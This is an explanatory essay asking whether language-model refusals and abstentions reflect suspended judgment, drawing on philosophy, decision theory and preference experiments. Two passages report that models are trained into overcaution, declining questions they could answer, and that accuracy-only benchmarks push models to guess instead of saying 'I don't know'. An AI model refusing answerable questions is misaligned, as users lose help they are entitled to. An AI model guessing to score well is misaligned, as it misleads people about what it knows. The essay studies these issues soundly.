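# Refusals and abstentions by language models as evidence of suspended judgment

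## What suspended judgment is, and what else can make a model decline

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often decline to answer. They write that they don't know, that they can't help with a request, or that both sides have a point. An *abstention* is any response that withholds an answer or a choice, whatever its cause. A *refusal* is an abstention on grounds of safety, ethics or policy. Researchers mostly infer what models believe and prefer from the models' answers. Abstentions are hard to interpret because they may be a sign that the model has no settled view, or may have nothing to do with its view.

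Suppose a user can donate to only one charity and asks a model to choose between one that hands out malaria nets and one that pays for cataract surgery. The model replies, "I can't choose between these." It could give this same reply for several reasons. It may have weighed the two and found them exactly equal. It may have found each better in its own way, with nothing to settle how lives trade off against sight. It may have had too little information about cost to make any judgment. It may rank the nets first but withhold the ranking because its developer trained it to stay out of such choices. Or it may give a stock reply to anything that resembles a moral dilemma, without weighing the charities at all.

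### The dispute over suspended judgment

*Suspended judgment* is a neutral attitude toward a question that one has considered. If considering the question weren't required, a rock would count as suspending judgment about tomorrow's weather, since it holds no belief either way. A person can also lack a belief without suspending judgment. Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, describes Satsuki, who knows that Saturn has several moons but has never thought about how many. Satsuki would be undecided if someone raised the question, but is not undecided yet. A model that replied without processing the differences between the two charities would be in the same position, however balanced its reply sounded.

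Philosophers disagree about what suspension takes beyond this. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, argues that a person suspends judgment on a question if and only if they are in an inquiring state of mind about it. This means that the question is on their research agenda and that they are at least minimally sensitive to information that would help to settle it. Part of the case is linguistic, since officials who suspend a match, rather than cancel it, plan to resume it. Another part concerns defective questions. Someone who knows that Thomas Jefferson never owned a Ferrari shouldn't wonder what color it was. Suspending judgment about its color seems equally out of place, which makes sense if suspending is a kind of asking.

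But people also suspend judgment on questions they have stopped working on. Matthew McGrath, in an exchange with Friedman, imagines someone who thinks that more inquiry now would be futile and plans to resume when better evidence arrives next year. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of Judgment Is a Question-Directed Attitude*, replies that an inquiring attitude is a state that need not lead to any activity. Similarly, a detective who has run out of leads can stay curious for years about how the thief got out of the building.

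If Friedman is right, a person who says "I don't know" and drops the question has not suspended judgment, and the same would go for a model that says "I can't choose between these." The question would have to stay open in the model's processing. For example, if the user mentions three messages later that the surgery costs half what they first said, the model should consider how the new figure affects the choice. A missing follow-up question would prove little, since a question can stay open without being actively pursued. A chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations could hold a question open only until the conversation ends.

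On Wagner's account, a person is undecided when a question is or has been on their agenda, at least two answers still look viable to them, and they have settled on none. Suspending judgment is the further act of committing to that indecision. Uriah, an amateur astronomer reading about what came before the Big Bang, is undecided but has not suspended judgment, having no opinion yet and still looking for an answer. People commit to indecision in different ways. Agnes, a physicist, has concluded after decades of work that science will never answer the question, and treats indecision as the result of her inquiry. She suspends judgment by closing the question, which is close to the reverse of Friedman's picture. Jane, a juror, has heard one of four witnesses and leans toward a guilty verdict, but resolves to stay undecided until the others have testified. Luke, a lay judge, has heard an illegally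 obtained tape. He believes what is on it, but considers the defendant's guilt as if he were undecided about the tape.

A model could produce the same sentence in any of these conditions, and only its later behavior would tell them apart. A model like Jane would name the information it needed, such as the number of people each charity reaches, and choose once the user supplied it. A model like Agnes would not look for more figures, though a good argument against its reason for giving up should return it to plain indecision. A familiar case like Luke's is a chatbot that leaves out what it learned elsewhere because the user told it to answer only from an attached document.

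Guilielmo, in *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, thinks that suspension requires no commitment. If asked whether it is raining right now in Tegucigalpa, many people will briefly consider the question, find that they cannot say, and leave it there without taking a stance. For Guilielmo, suspended judgment is an inability to judge non-arbitrarily that results from a completed examination of the question. This cause distinguishes it from a mere lack of opinion.

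Friedman argued against older views of this kind with an example. A man starts to consider a question, but a plumber interrupts him and he drops it. He has considered the question and believes neither answer, yet he is not suspending judgment. Guilielmo replies that the man stopped considering the question without finishing, just as a cook who goes to answer the door has not finished cooking. This reply seems right, but it depends heavily on what counts as finishing.

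Of these accounts, Guilielmo's is probably the easiest for a model to satisfy, because the examination can be brief and the subject need not be aware of being uncertain. A model could still fail the causal condition, since a reply triggered only by the form of the prompt does not come from examining the options. One could test for this by changing the details of the charities and seeing whether the abstention changes. A *forced choice*, a test format in which the only permitted responses are the options themselves, would not by itself settle whether the model has suspended judgment. Its pick may be a guess, just as a spectator can guess whether a penalty kick will go in while being quite unable to judge.

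The most radical position is that some suspension of judgment involves no neutrality. In *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance*, Flamini (2024) argues that one thing people call suspending judgment is deliberately not using any answer to a question as a premise in a given context, whatever one believes. In one example, Jana, a detective, hates the politician Tex and is convinced that he committed a murder, but she investigates without presupposing his guilt. In another, she is certain that the Earth is round but doesn't rely on this when talking to a flat-earther friend, to avoid a quarrel. Flamini concludes that "suspension of judgment" can mean either a lack of belief or a policy about which premises to use.

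A chatbot trained not to take sides may behave much as Jana does with her friend. If a model can do anything deliberately, its neutral reply might count as suspended judgment in Flamini's sense, but the reply would then be no evidence that the model lacks a view. To find out whether a model has a settled belief, it is better to reserve "suspended judgment" for the neutral state and to describe Jana's policy as leaving a belief unused.

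These accounts all describe people, and whether a model has attitudes of any sort is a further question. According to *interpretationism*, a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behavior as roughly rational. On this view, a model suspends judgment if attributing suspended judgment to it explains its whole pattern of answers and abstentions better than any other attribution.

### Degrees of belief and ties between options

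Much of decision theory uses *credence*, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, instead of all-or-nothing belief. Someone who trusts a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain. An *imprecise credence* is a belief state that has to be represented by a set of probabilities, with no single number privileged. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (del Rio, 2022) gives the example of a person who hears only that the chance of rain is 60 percent or higher. That person's credence might cover the range from 0.6 to 1.

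A range of this kind can mean two different things. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985), the philosopher Isaac Levi compares the mind to a black box. Observers may use a range because they cannot read the exact number inside the box. Alternatively, the box may contain no exact number, and several probabilities may be permissible for working out what to do. Levi calls the first case imprecision and the second indeterminacy, though later writers, including del Rio, call the second "imprecise credence". Measurements of models can be ambiguous in the same way. If a researcher asks a model twenty times how likely it is that the nets save more lives, and the replies scatter between 0.2 and 0.8, the model may have an imprecise credence, or it may have a precise one that the method measures badly.

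A precise credence of 0.5 and an imprecise credence of 0.2 to 0.8 have different consequences for betting. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if a certain claim is true. With a precise credence of 0.5, the ticket's expected value is $5, so buying is better at $4.99, passing is better at $5.01, and the two tie only at $5. With an imprecise credence of 0.2 to 0.8, the expected value ranges from $2 to $8. At any price between those, buying is better on some permissible probabilities and passing is better on others. Levi's rule is that an option is open to a rational agent if it comes out best on at least one permissible probability, so both options are open, and they stay open if the price drops by a cent. Levi then allows further considerations, such as security against loss, to narrow the options.

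Del Rio argues that suspended judgment is not identical to either of these states. In a large lottery with exactly one more winning ticket than losing tickets, the credence that a given ticket wins should be a little above 0.5. Suspending judgment about the ticket still seems reasonable, so suspension can't be a credence of exactly 0.5.

Equating suspended judgment with a wider band of credences still fails in some cases. Suppose we know only that an urn holds at least one marble and that every marble in it is red or blue. It is reasonable to suspend judgment on whether the first marble is blue, whether the next one is, and whether they all are. But if we give each marble an independent credence of 0.5 of being blue, then with only three marbles the credence that all are blue is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is already below 0.2, and the credence that at least one is blue is 0.875. If the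 band's floor is lowered to 0.0001, the credence that all are blue falls below it at fourteen marbles. Any band that stops short of 0 and 1 is too narrow for some number of marbles.

One could count every precise credence strictly between 0 and 1 as suspension, but then nobody could believe anything without being certain of it. Or one could say that a person with no idea has an imprecise credence covering everything from 0 to 1. Del Rio attributes this view to several defenders of imprecise credence, including James Joyce. But someone may have no idea whether two unrelated claims are both true, and no idea whether at least one of them is, and still be more confident that at least one is. If both states are the same range from 0 to 1, the ranges don't reflect this difference in confidence. Defenders can adjust the view, for instance by leaving out the endpoints, but del Rio thinks that every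 version has a serious problem. For models, this means that an output probability of 0.5 does not establish suspended judgment, nor does one of 0.875 rule it out.

Preferences can also fail to settle a choice in two ways. *Indifference* is valuing two options exactly equally, so that any small improvement to one breaks the tie. A shopper choosing between two identical cans of soup will take either, but if the price of one drops by a cent, the shopper will take that one. *Incomparability* is neither preferring one of two options nor being indifferent between them, and economists call preferences with such pairs incomplete. Someone torn between a job near aging parents and a more interesting job abroad may stay torn when one employer adds $100 to the salary. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this resistance to small improvements as the mark of incomparability, and experiments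 on people use it as a test. Ruth Chang has argued that some of these options are comparable after all, through a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, which Chang calls parity and which also leaves the choice unsettled after a small improvement.

On Levi's view, a person can suspend judgment between rival values as well as between rival probabilities. Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, discusses a disagreement between George and Tony over the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first, phased withdrawal second, and leaving at once last. Tony ranks them in the reverse order. They value the possible outcomes alike and differ only over how likely each one is, but they have to act together. To deliberate without begging the question, they retreat to a position in which both men's probabilities are permissible. Levi distinguishes this from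 assigning probabilities to who is right. If George and Tony gave each other's probabilities even odds of being right, they would arrive at an average, which is a new and definite probability judgment, and they would no longer be suspending judgment.

Suspending judgment in this way still rules out some options. For example, each man might score his favorite option 1 and his least favorite 0. If both give phased withdrawal 0.4, every weighted average of their views leaves it at 0.4 and gives either staying or leaving at least 0.5. Withdrawal then never comes out best, so they should not choose it. If both give it 0.6, an even average ranks it first, and all three options are open. When the two men also differ over values, Levi has them keep all four pairings of either man's probabilities with either man's values. Levi's book *Hard Choices* defends the underlying general claim that an agent's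 competing values need not reduce to a single ranking and that a rational choice need only be admissible.

This gives a more specific prediction about the charity case than "the model can't decide." A model that suspends judgment between the value of saving lives and the value of restoring sight should still turn down a third charity that does worse than the nets on both counts. If it also writes "I can't choose between these" when comparing that charity with the nets, suspended judgment between the two values is a poor explanation of its replies.

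### Other reasons for declining

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, groups the reasons for abstaining under the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The query may be ambiguous or incomplete, come with conflicting information, or ask for something that no person or model could know. The model may lack knowledge, meaning that it is not confident enough in its answer. Human values are a reason to abstain when answering could compromise safety, privacy or fairness.

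Wen and colleagues also formalize this. A system scores how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response fit human values, each from 0 to 1. If any score is 0, the system abstains completely. For intermediate scores, the designer decides how to combine them, for example by a weighted average or a threshold. The result is a single value, so an outsider who sees only the abstention cannot tell which score caused it. The wording of the reply helps somewhat. Wen and colleagues list replies in which the model says it cannot assist, disputes the question, sets out several perspectives without preferring one, answers cautiously with a disclaimer, or says it lacks the knowledge to answer. However, a reply such as "I can't choose between these" could plausibly fit more than one of these types.

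The engineers' categories also don't match the philosophers' states. The questions about the color of Jefferson's Ferrari and the events before the Big Bang both fall under the heading "the query", but the right response to the Ferrari question is to reject it, while Agnes's response to the Big Bang question is a clear case of suspended judgment. Abstentions from lack of knowledge come closest to what Guilielmo describes. Wen and colleagues put requests for the model's personal opinions or values under the heading "human values", and recommend abstaining on the ground that such questions treat the model as a person. A developer who followed this advice would train a model to abstain on the questions a researcher would use to find out whether it has preferences.

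The format of the prompt is a fourth cause. The charity question might offer only two labeled options and require a one-letter answer. It might add a *neutral answer*, a permitted response such as "equal," "depends" or "unknown" that picks neither option, or it might let the model write a paragraph. A model could abstain under one format and choose under another while whatever views it has about nets and surgery stay the same, so an abstention rate depends on the prompt format as well as the model.

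Models learn most of their refusal behavior in *post-training*, after they have learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In one part of it, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with the replies they want. Wen and colleagues' survey describes work in which Yang and colleagues replaced a model's wrong or uncertain replies with "I don't know" and trained the model on the result. Developers teach safety refusals similarly, with examples of harmful requests and suitable replies. In another part, preference training, developers compare or score different responses and train the model to make the better-rated ones more likely. If an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer, the model learns to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. In one study in the survey, a small number of safety examples reduced harmful replies without hurting general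 ability, but too many made models overly defensive. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" likewise led models to decline questions that they could have answered. Preference training can correct this, or make it worse if the ratings favor caution.

None of these procedures requires the model to have suspended judgment when it declines. The training rewards certain words after certain prompts. A model could earn the reward by relying on some internal signal of its own uncertainty, or by learning which kinds of question usually go with "I don't know." Both methods would produce similar responses to questions like the training examples, but should produce different responses to unfamiliar ones. The research that Wen and colleagues collected up to 2024 was split on what happens in unfamiliar cases. Zhang and colleagues argued that learning to decline is a general skill that carries over between tasks,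 while Feng and colleagues found that it carried over poorly to new subject areas and to other models.

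## How experiments on people separate indecision from indifference

Experiments on people can show indecision without the complications of post-training, because no developer has rewarded the subjects for saying "I can't choose," and an experimenter can pay them to answer carefully. But most of these experiments use forced choice, which cannot show incomparability. Suppose a job candidate must choose immediately between a job near aging parents and a more interesting one abroad. A candidate who prefers the job near home will name it, but so may one who finds the two exactly equal, or one who has no idea how to weigh parents against interesting work. The experimenter records "home" in every case. Asking again a week later doesn't help much, because the indifferent candidate and the undecided one could both switch.

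Researchers sometimes want to model preferences as complete. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes how they can do this, and keep the mathematics simple, by limiting what they study, for instance by looking only at what people choose and ignoring what they judge. The completeness is then partly a product of the method.

### Adding a small raise

The sweetening test checks whether a small improvement to one of two options is enough to make a person prefer it. Suppose a candidate cannot choose between a job at home and a job abroad, each paying $80,000, and the home employer then adds $500. The candidate certainly prefers the home job at $80,500 to the same job at $80,000. If the two original offers were exactly equal in value, anything better than one would also be better than the other, so the improved home job would be better than the job abroad, and a candidate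 who still cannot choose was not indifferent between the original offers.

A candidate may overlook a raise of $5, and a raise of $40,000 would settle most such choices. An experimenter can increase the raise in steps, first on one job and then on the other, to find the smallest amount that settles the choice. If the candidate is truly indifferent, that will be the first raise they notice.

This version relies on what the candidate says, and someone hiding a preference from the parents would say "I can't choose" at any salary. In 2006, Danan and Ziegelmeyer designed an experiment that relies on a costly action instead. According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022), subjects could commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of cash, or keep both open and decide a week later. Either option was worth slightly more if they committed to it immediately. In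 the job example, the candidate could accept either job now with an extra $500, or decide in a week without the $500. A candidate with a clear preference should take the preferred job now, and an indifferent candidate should take either job now, since both would get the extra money. Danan and Ziegelmeyer interpreted giving up that money to wait as a sign that a person found the options incomparable.

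But a candidate might wait because they expect to learn something during the week, such as the result of a parent's medical test. That candidate could have complete preferences and be paying $500 for information. Waiting is better evidence of indecision when nothing relevant will happen during the delay.

### Betting on a claim and against it

Indecision about facts requires a different test. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Rigotti start from a model by the economist Truman Bewley, in which a person prefers one gamble to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability in the person's set. This is stricter than Levi's rule, under which one favorable probability is enough to keep an option open.

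Suppose one ticket costs $0.50 and pays $1 if a certain claim is true, and a second costs $0.50 and pays $1 if the claim is false. An agent has an imprecise credence of 0.4 to 0.7 in the claim. The first ticket is worth between $0.40 and $0.70, so the expected result of buying it ranges from a loss of 10 cents to a gain of 20 cents. The second is worth between $0.30 and $0.60, so the expected result ranges from a loss of 20 cents to a gain of 10 cents. An agent who bets only when every probability from 0.4 to 0.7 favors the bet will decline both.

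An agent with a precise credence *p* expects to gain *p* − 0.5 dollars from the first ticket and 0.5 − *p* dollars from the second. These add up to zero, so one ticket has a positive expected gain unless *p* is exactly 0.5. At *p* = 0.6, for example, the first ticket has an expected gain of 10 cents. At *p* = 0.5, the agent has no reason to buy either ticket, but it also has no strict reason to decline.

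The calculation assumes that the agent cares only about expected money. Someone with a credence of 0.5 who dislikes risk will decline both tickets for that reason alone. An experimenter can test for this by offering the same bet on a fair coin. If an agent with a precise credence accepts the coin bet, it should also accept at least one of the tickets, because it must assign a probability of at least 0.5 to either the claim or its negation. An agent who accepts the coin bet but declines both tickets is reacting to something other than risk.

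The philosopher Adam Elga uses bets of this kind to argue that imprecise credences are irrational. If each ticket costs $0.45, the two together cost $0.90 and pay $1 whatever happens. The agent with a credence of 0.4 to 0.7 may decline each ticket when they are offered separately, and miss a certain profit of $0.10. Even if Elga is right about rationality, the test can still show how an agent behaves.

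### Letting subjects answer "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 639 Americans online and had them compare gambles on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Another paid $9 if it was not and $11 if it was. Subjects compared each of these with 25 gambles, once under forced choice and once with four possible answers. They could rank the first gamble higher, the second higher, or both exactly the same, or say that they didn't know how they ranked them.

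To encourage subjects to use the fourth answer honestly, the experimenters told them that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then choose a gamble for them from a pair they had not compared. The algorithm ignored any question that a subject answered with "I don't know." Subjects therefore had a reason to rank the gambles when they knew their preference, and to abstain when a guess might mislead the algorithm.

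Thirty-nine percent of subjects said "I don't know" at least once, and those who did said it an average of 3.3 times in 50 questions. Across all subjects, it was the answer in only about 3 percent of comparisons. Several checks suggest that subjects meant something different by "I don't know" than by "exactly the same." When the experimenters asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93 percent answered "exactly the same" and under 1 percent answered "I don't know." Subjects also tended to call gambles equal when the payoffs were similar and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were far apart. In a separate test with 200 new subjects, the experimenters hid some of the payoffs or replaced them with awkward arithmetic, and 76 percent said "I don't know" at least once.

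Another check does little to separate indecision from indifference, because both predict the same pattern. If a subject cannot rank a gamble against the $14/$2 gamble, they should not rank the $14/$2 gamble above an improved version of the other gamble. About 80 percent of the relevant strict preferences fit this pattern, but nearly the same share did when the subject had reported indifference. The sweetening test would measure how often subjects still answer "I don't know" after the improvement, but these percentages exclude those answers.

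The experiment also bears on whether people are unsure about the facts or about what they want. Among subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 percent reported incomplete preferences, against 36 percent of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti replaced the dictionary with a card draw at known odds, the figure was 37 percent, about the same as before. The difficulty for most subjects therefore seems to have been deciding how much risk to take, so an abstention on a bet need not reflect an imprecise credence.

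When forced to choose, subjects contradicted 14 percent of the strict preferences they had stated when they were free to abstain. These reversals were most common on the questions where other subjects said "I don't know," with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. If every reversal counts as hidden incomparability, 98 percent of subjects had incomplete preferences, which is probably far too high. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that people may instead choose with some randomness, and that their data fit both explanations. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney tested experimentally why people mix their choices between options, and found that random variation accounted for most cases and incomplete preferences for few. The 39 percent who said outright that they didn't know are better evidence of incomplete preferences than the reversals are.

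Other methods give very different rates of indecision. Nielsen and Rigotti's review of earlier experiments includes one in which about 10 percent of subjects showed indecision and another in which 87 percent did. In the first, saying "I don't know" let the experimenter choose for the subject. In the second, subjects could say they were unsure but still had to name a single switching point, so they lost nothing by admitting doubt.

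### Choosing several options, or none

Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, tried to separate indecision from indifference without asking subjects about either. Subjects made 50 decisions between sets of goods and could select more than one option from each menu. In one treatment, they could also put off the choice at a small expected cost. This gave them a natural way to show indifference, by selecting two options, and indecision, by selecting none.

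But some undecided people select everything they have no reason to reject, so either an undecided or an indifferent candidate may select both jobs. The experimenter can help distinguish them by adding a third option, the home job with a $500 raise. An indifferent candidate will select only the improved home job, since it beats both of the others. An undecided candidate who rejects only what is clearly worse will reject the original home job but select the other two. An undecided candidate who selects an option only if it is at least as good as every other will put off the choice.

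Gerasimou compared each subject's decisions with the best-fitting version of each pattern. About 55 percent of subjects fit at least one pattern well. The best fit was ordinary utility maximization, which requires a complete ranking, for 33 percent and one of the two kinds of incomplete preference for 22 percent. The revealed preferences usually included some real ties, and in the incomplete ones, indifference and indecision were often distinct. The other 45 percent of subjects fit none of the patterns well, so inconsistent behavior alone is a poor reason to call someone undecided.

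### Is declining just a third option?

An economist who believes that preferences are complete can say that a person who declines both options has chosen a third. Asking an employer for more time keeps both offers open and postpones an unpleasant phone call, so a candidate might rank it first, the home job second and the job abroad third. This candidate would decline to choose between the jobs despite having a complete ranking.

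One way to tell indecision from indifference is to charge people for putting off a choice. Costa-Gomes and colleagues showed students menus of up to five headsets that cost about the same but differed in strengths such as a famous brand or a wireless connection. Some students had to choose from every menu, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now." At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each student, who then made a final choice from it. One student in four won the headset they chose. In the second of two experiments, winners who had put off choosing from that menu lost £0.50 of an £8 endowment, and winners who switched from an earlier choice lost £6.

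Across both experiments, 35 percent of the students who could defer did so at least once. In the first experiment, they could try on the headsets before the final choice, so some may have paid to defer in order to learn more about them. In the second, they learned nothing new, and the rate of deferral was not significantly different. But the charge for deferring applied only to winners and only to one of the 26 menus, so the average cost of deferring on a given menu was about half a penny. Deferring also protected students from the £6 charge for changing their minds. Their willingness to pay is therefore better evidence against complete carelessness than against a mild preference for waiting.

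Consistency provides further evidence. Among students who could defer, 71 percent never contradicted themselves in their choices, against 57 percent of those who had to choose every time. Part of this gap arises because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. After Costa-Gomes and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap fell from 14 percentage points to about 4. A personality questionnaire provides somewhat better evidence. When students had to choose, only 47 percent of the most indecisive were fully consistent, against 70 percent of the most decisive. When they could defer, the figures were 78 and 72 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Forced choice seems to have reduced consistency mainly among indecisive students.

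The first experiment also included menus with only one headset. Deferring on these menus could only lose money, but 58 students did it at least once. The experimenters left them out of the main analysis because their other deferrals were hard to interpret. These students may have misunderstood the rules or disliked committing to anything. Whatever the reason, they would sometimes have deferred without finding the options hard to compare.

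Willingness to pay can also mean different things depending on what the payment buys. Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl in which subjects could let a random device choose between a lottery and a bet with unknown odds. Half of the subjects used the device more than once. Of these, about half would never pay for it, and about a third always would. Cettolin and Riedl interpreted refusal to pay as a sign of indecision, and payment as a sign of a taste for randomizing. Danan and Ziegelmeyer instead took payment as a sign of indecision. The two readings are compatible because an undecided person may want time to think, which a coin toss doesn't provide.

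A story that Costa-Gomes and colleagues quote about the economist Thomas Schelling is harder to explain with the third-option view. Schelling went to a bookstore to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, and left with neither, though he would happily have bought either had it been the only one there. If he preferred buying the first encyclopedia to leaving empty-handed, the presence of a second should not have made leaving his top choice. His difficulty was in comparing the two. A defender of complete preferences could still say that Schelling wanted to avoid the effort of comparing them, which he would not have faced with only one.

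Experimenters can also answer the objection by changing what happens when a person declines to choose. If declining means taking the home job in one version of the test and the job abroad in the other, declining no longer leads to a third outcome. A candidate who prefers the home job will decline in the first version and choose the home job in the second. If the job that isn't the default comes with an extra $500, an undecided candidate may still stay with the default in both versions, but an indifferent one should switch to get the money.

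In the ticket example, a pessimist with complete preferences who values every bet at its lowest permissible probability also declines both $0.50 tickets, given the same range of 0.4 to 0.7. The earlier test therefore cannot distinguish the pessimist from someone who cannot rank the options and acts only when every probability favors it. Now suppose each of them already owns the ticket that pays if the claim is true and is offered $0.50 for it. The pessimist values the ticket at $0.40 and sells. The other person keeps it because it might be worth $0.70, and so stays with the default whether that means having the ticket or not having it.

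However, people also stick with defaults for other reasons. In an experiment by Jack Knetsch, about nine in ten students who received a mug kept it when they could have swapped it for chocolate, and about nine in ten who received chocolate kept that. Psychologists usually explain this by saying that people dislike losing what they already own. Varying the default rules out a fixed ranking of the mug and the chocolate, but it doesn't show on its own that the students were undecided.

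### Conflict, missing opinions and low effort

People might also say what kind of difficulty they are having. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person as having several priorities that can favor different options. They use "conflict" for cases where strong priorities favor opposite options, such as choosing whether a runaway trolley hits the person's mother or 1,000 strangers. They use "indifference" for cases where no priority strongly favors either option, such as choosing whether the trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

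Their model calculates the total weighted evidence from all the priorities and the net evidence left after opposing evidence cancels. Suppose two equally weighted priorities favor different options by 0.8 and 0.7. The total is 0.75 and the net is only 0.05, so the person is in conflict. If the priorities favor those options by only 0.02 and 0.01, the total is 0.015 and the person is indifferent. Indifference in this sense doesn't require exact equality, so a person might still be indifferent after a small improvement to the sandwich because the total is still too low to matter. The sweetening test could therefore fail to distinguish conflict from indifference, and asking how much is at stake would be better.

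Flanigan and Si tested the model in simulations rather than in a new experiment on people. Allowing reports of indecision often let a learning algorithm find a person's priorities with far fewer questions. Offering separate answers for conflict and indifference was almost no better than offering a single "undecided" answer. They also recoded 20 interviews from an earlier study in which people talked through who should receive a kidney, and in 18 they found signs of indecision such as hedging, going back and forth, or discomfort at having to choose. This is modest evidence, because people also hedge when they think aloud about easy questions. Flanigan and Si cite more direct evidence from kidney-allocation experiments by McElfresh and colleagues, whose subjects often used an explicit option to report indecision.

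The simulations assume that people report their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si note that real people might overuse the undecided option because it saves them the effort of deciding. Survey researchers have argued about this for decades. Some worry that people invent opinions to please an interviewer. When George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans around 1980 about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, about a third gave an opinion. A "don't know" option should reduce such answers by giving people without a view an easy way to say so.

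The psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed another explanation for why people choose "don't know". Answering well requires a respondent to understand the question, search their memory and form a judgment. A tired or bored respondent may settle for an acceptable reply, and "don't know" is the easiest one. Krosnick called this satisficing. In 2002, he and his colleagues reported nine experiments within three household surveys that compared the two explanations. "No opinion" was more common among respondents who had less education or put little effort into the interview, and on questions that came late. Leaving the option out did not make answers less stable over time, as it should have done if many of the extra answers were invented.

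This seems to conflict with Costa-Gomes and colleagues, who suggest that offering an "I don't know" option would help surveys measure people's views more accurately. Incentives may explain the difference. In a household survey, answering "don't know" saves effort and carries no penalty. In the headset experiment, a student who deferred risked losing money and would have to return to the menu if it came up at the end. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects took about 10.5 seconds to say "I don't know" and 8.8 to state a preference. That gap falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but people trying to save effort would be expected to say "I don't know" faster.

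### How much one abstention shows

How strongly an abstention suggests indecision depends on how often decided agents also abstain. Suppose that before we ask an agent a question, the probability that it is undecided is 0.3, and that undecided agents abstain 90 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 agents, 300 are undecided and 270 of those abstain. If decided agents abstain 10 percent of the time, 70 of the other 700 abstain too, and the probability that an agent who abstains is undecided is 270/340, or about 0.79. If decided agents abstain 90 percent of the time, 630 of them abstain, and the probability is 270/900, or 0.3, the same as before we asked.

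Asking a second question of the same kind helps only if the decided agents declined by chance. If each of the 70 again has a 10 percent chance of declining, about 7 will decline twice, compared with 243 of the undecided, and the probability that an agent who declined both times is undecided rises to 0.97. But if those 70 decline everything out of habit, all of them will decline again, while a tenth of the remaining undecided agents make a choice each time. The probability that an agent who has declined every question is undecided then falls to about 0.78 after two questions and 0.60 after ten. A menu with a single headset would be more useful, because most of the undecided agents would take the headset and the habitual decliners would not.

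## Saying "I don't know" to factual questions

Factual questions, unlike questions about job offers or headsets, have right answers, so a researcher can check whether a model declines the ones it would have gotten wrong. The researcher can also set a penalty for wrong answers, which determines how confident a model should be before it answers.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a quiz awards 1 point for a right answer, deducts *c* points for a wrong one and gives 0 for "I don't know." If a contestant's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns an expected *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points, which is more than 0 when *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*). Someone following a *threshold rule* answers only when their credence in their best answer exceeds a level, here *c*/(1 + *c*), set by the penalty for a wrong answer.

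Suppose a contestant is asked which country won the first soccer World Cup and has a precise credence of 0.7 in Uruguay. Answering is worthwhile if the penalty *c* is below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The expected score for answering is 0.1 points at a penalty of 2 and −0.2 points at a penalty of 3.

Another contestant has an imprecise credence of 0.6 to 0.8 that the answer is Uruguay. Answering is better than abstaining if the penalty is below 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 at a probability of 0.6, or below 0.8/0.2 = 4 at a probability of 0.8. Between 1.5 and 4, answering is better on some permissible probabilities and abstaining is better on others, so the contestant may do either under Levi's rule.

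| Penalty for a wrong answer | Credence needed to answer | Precise credence of 0.7 | Imprecise credence of 0.6 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | answer | answer |
| 2 | 0.67 | answer | either |
| 3 | 0.75 | abstain | either |
| 9 | 0.90 | abstain | abstain |

If both contestants abstain at a penalty of 3, we can't tell them apart, and a contestant with a credence of 0.1 would abstain too. Abstaining doesn't even show that a contestant has a neutral attitude. At a penalty of 9, a contestant who is 85 percent sure of Uruguay has a view but should still abstain, because the penalty for a wrong answer is too high.

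Repeating the question at several penalties helps tell the two contestants apart. The precise contestant switches from answering to abstaining once, at a penalty of 2.33, while the imprecise one could decline at 2 and answer at 3. But an imprecise contestant who abstains unless every probability favors answering will also switch just once, at 1.5, as would someone with a precise credence of 0.6. The quizmaster could separate these two by entering "Uruguay" automatically and letting contestants withdraw it. The contestant with a credence of 0.6 would withdraw it at any penalty above 1.5. An imprecise contestant who changes the default only if every probability favors the change would keep it until the penalty passed 4.

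Noise makes it harder to tell precise credences from imprecise ones. A contestant's credence might be precise at any moment but vary over time, with every value between 0.6 and 0.8 equally likely. This contestant always answers when the penalty is below 1.5, never answers when it is above 4, and answers a quarter of the time when it is 3. An imprecise contestant who picks arbitrarily between open options could produce the same record. One way to tell them apart is to average many of the contestant's estimates before each decision. For the noisy contestant, the variation would mostly cancel out, producing a sharp switch from answering to abstaining near a penalty of 2.33. Averaging gives an imprecise contestant no reason to settle on one number.

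### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know." *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proved that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. It also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing factual errors. Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models. As a result, Kalai and colleagues argue, models always behave as if they were taking a test.

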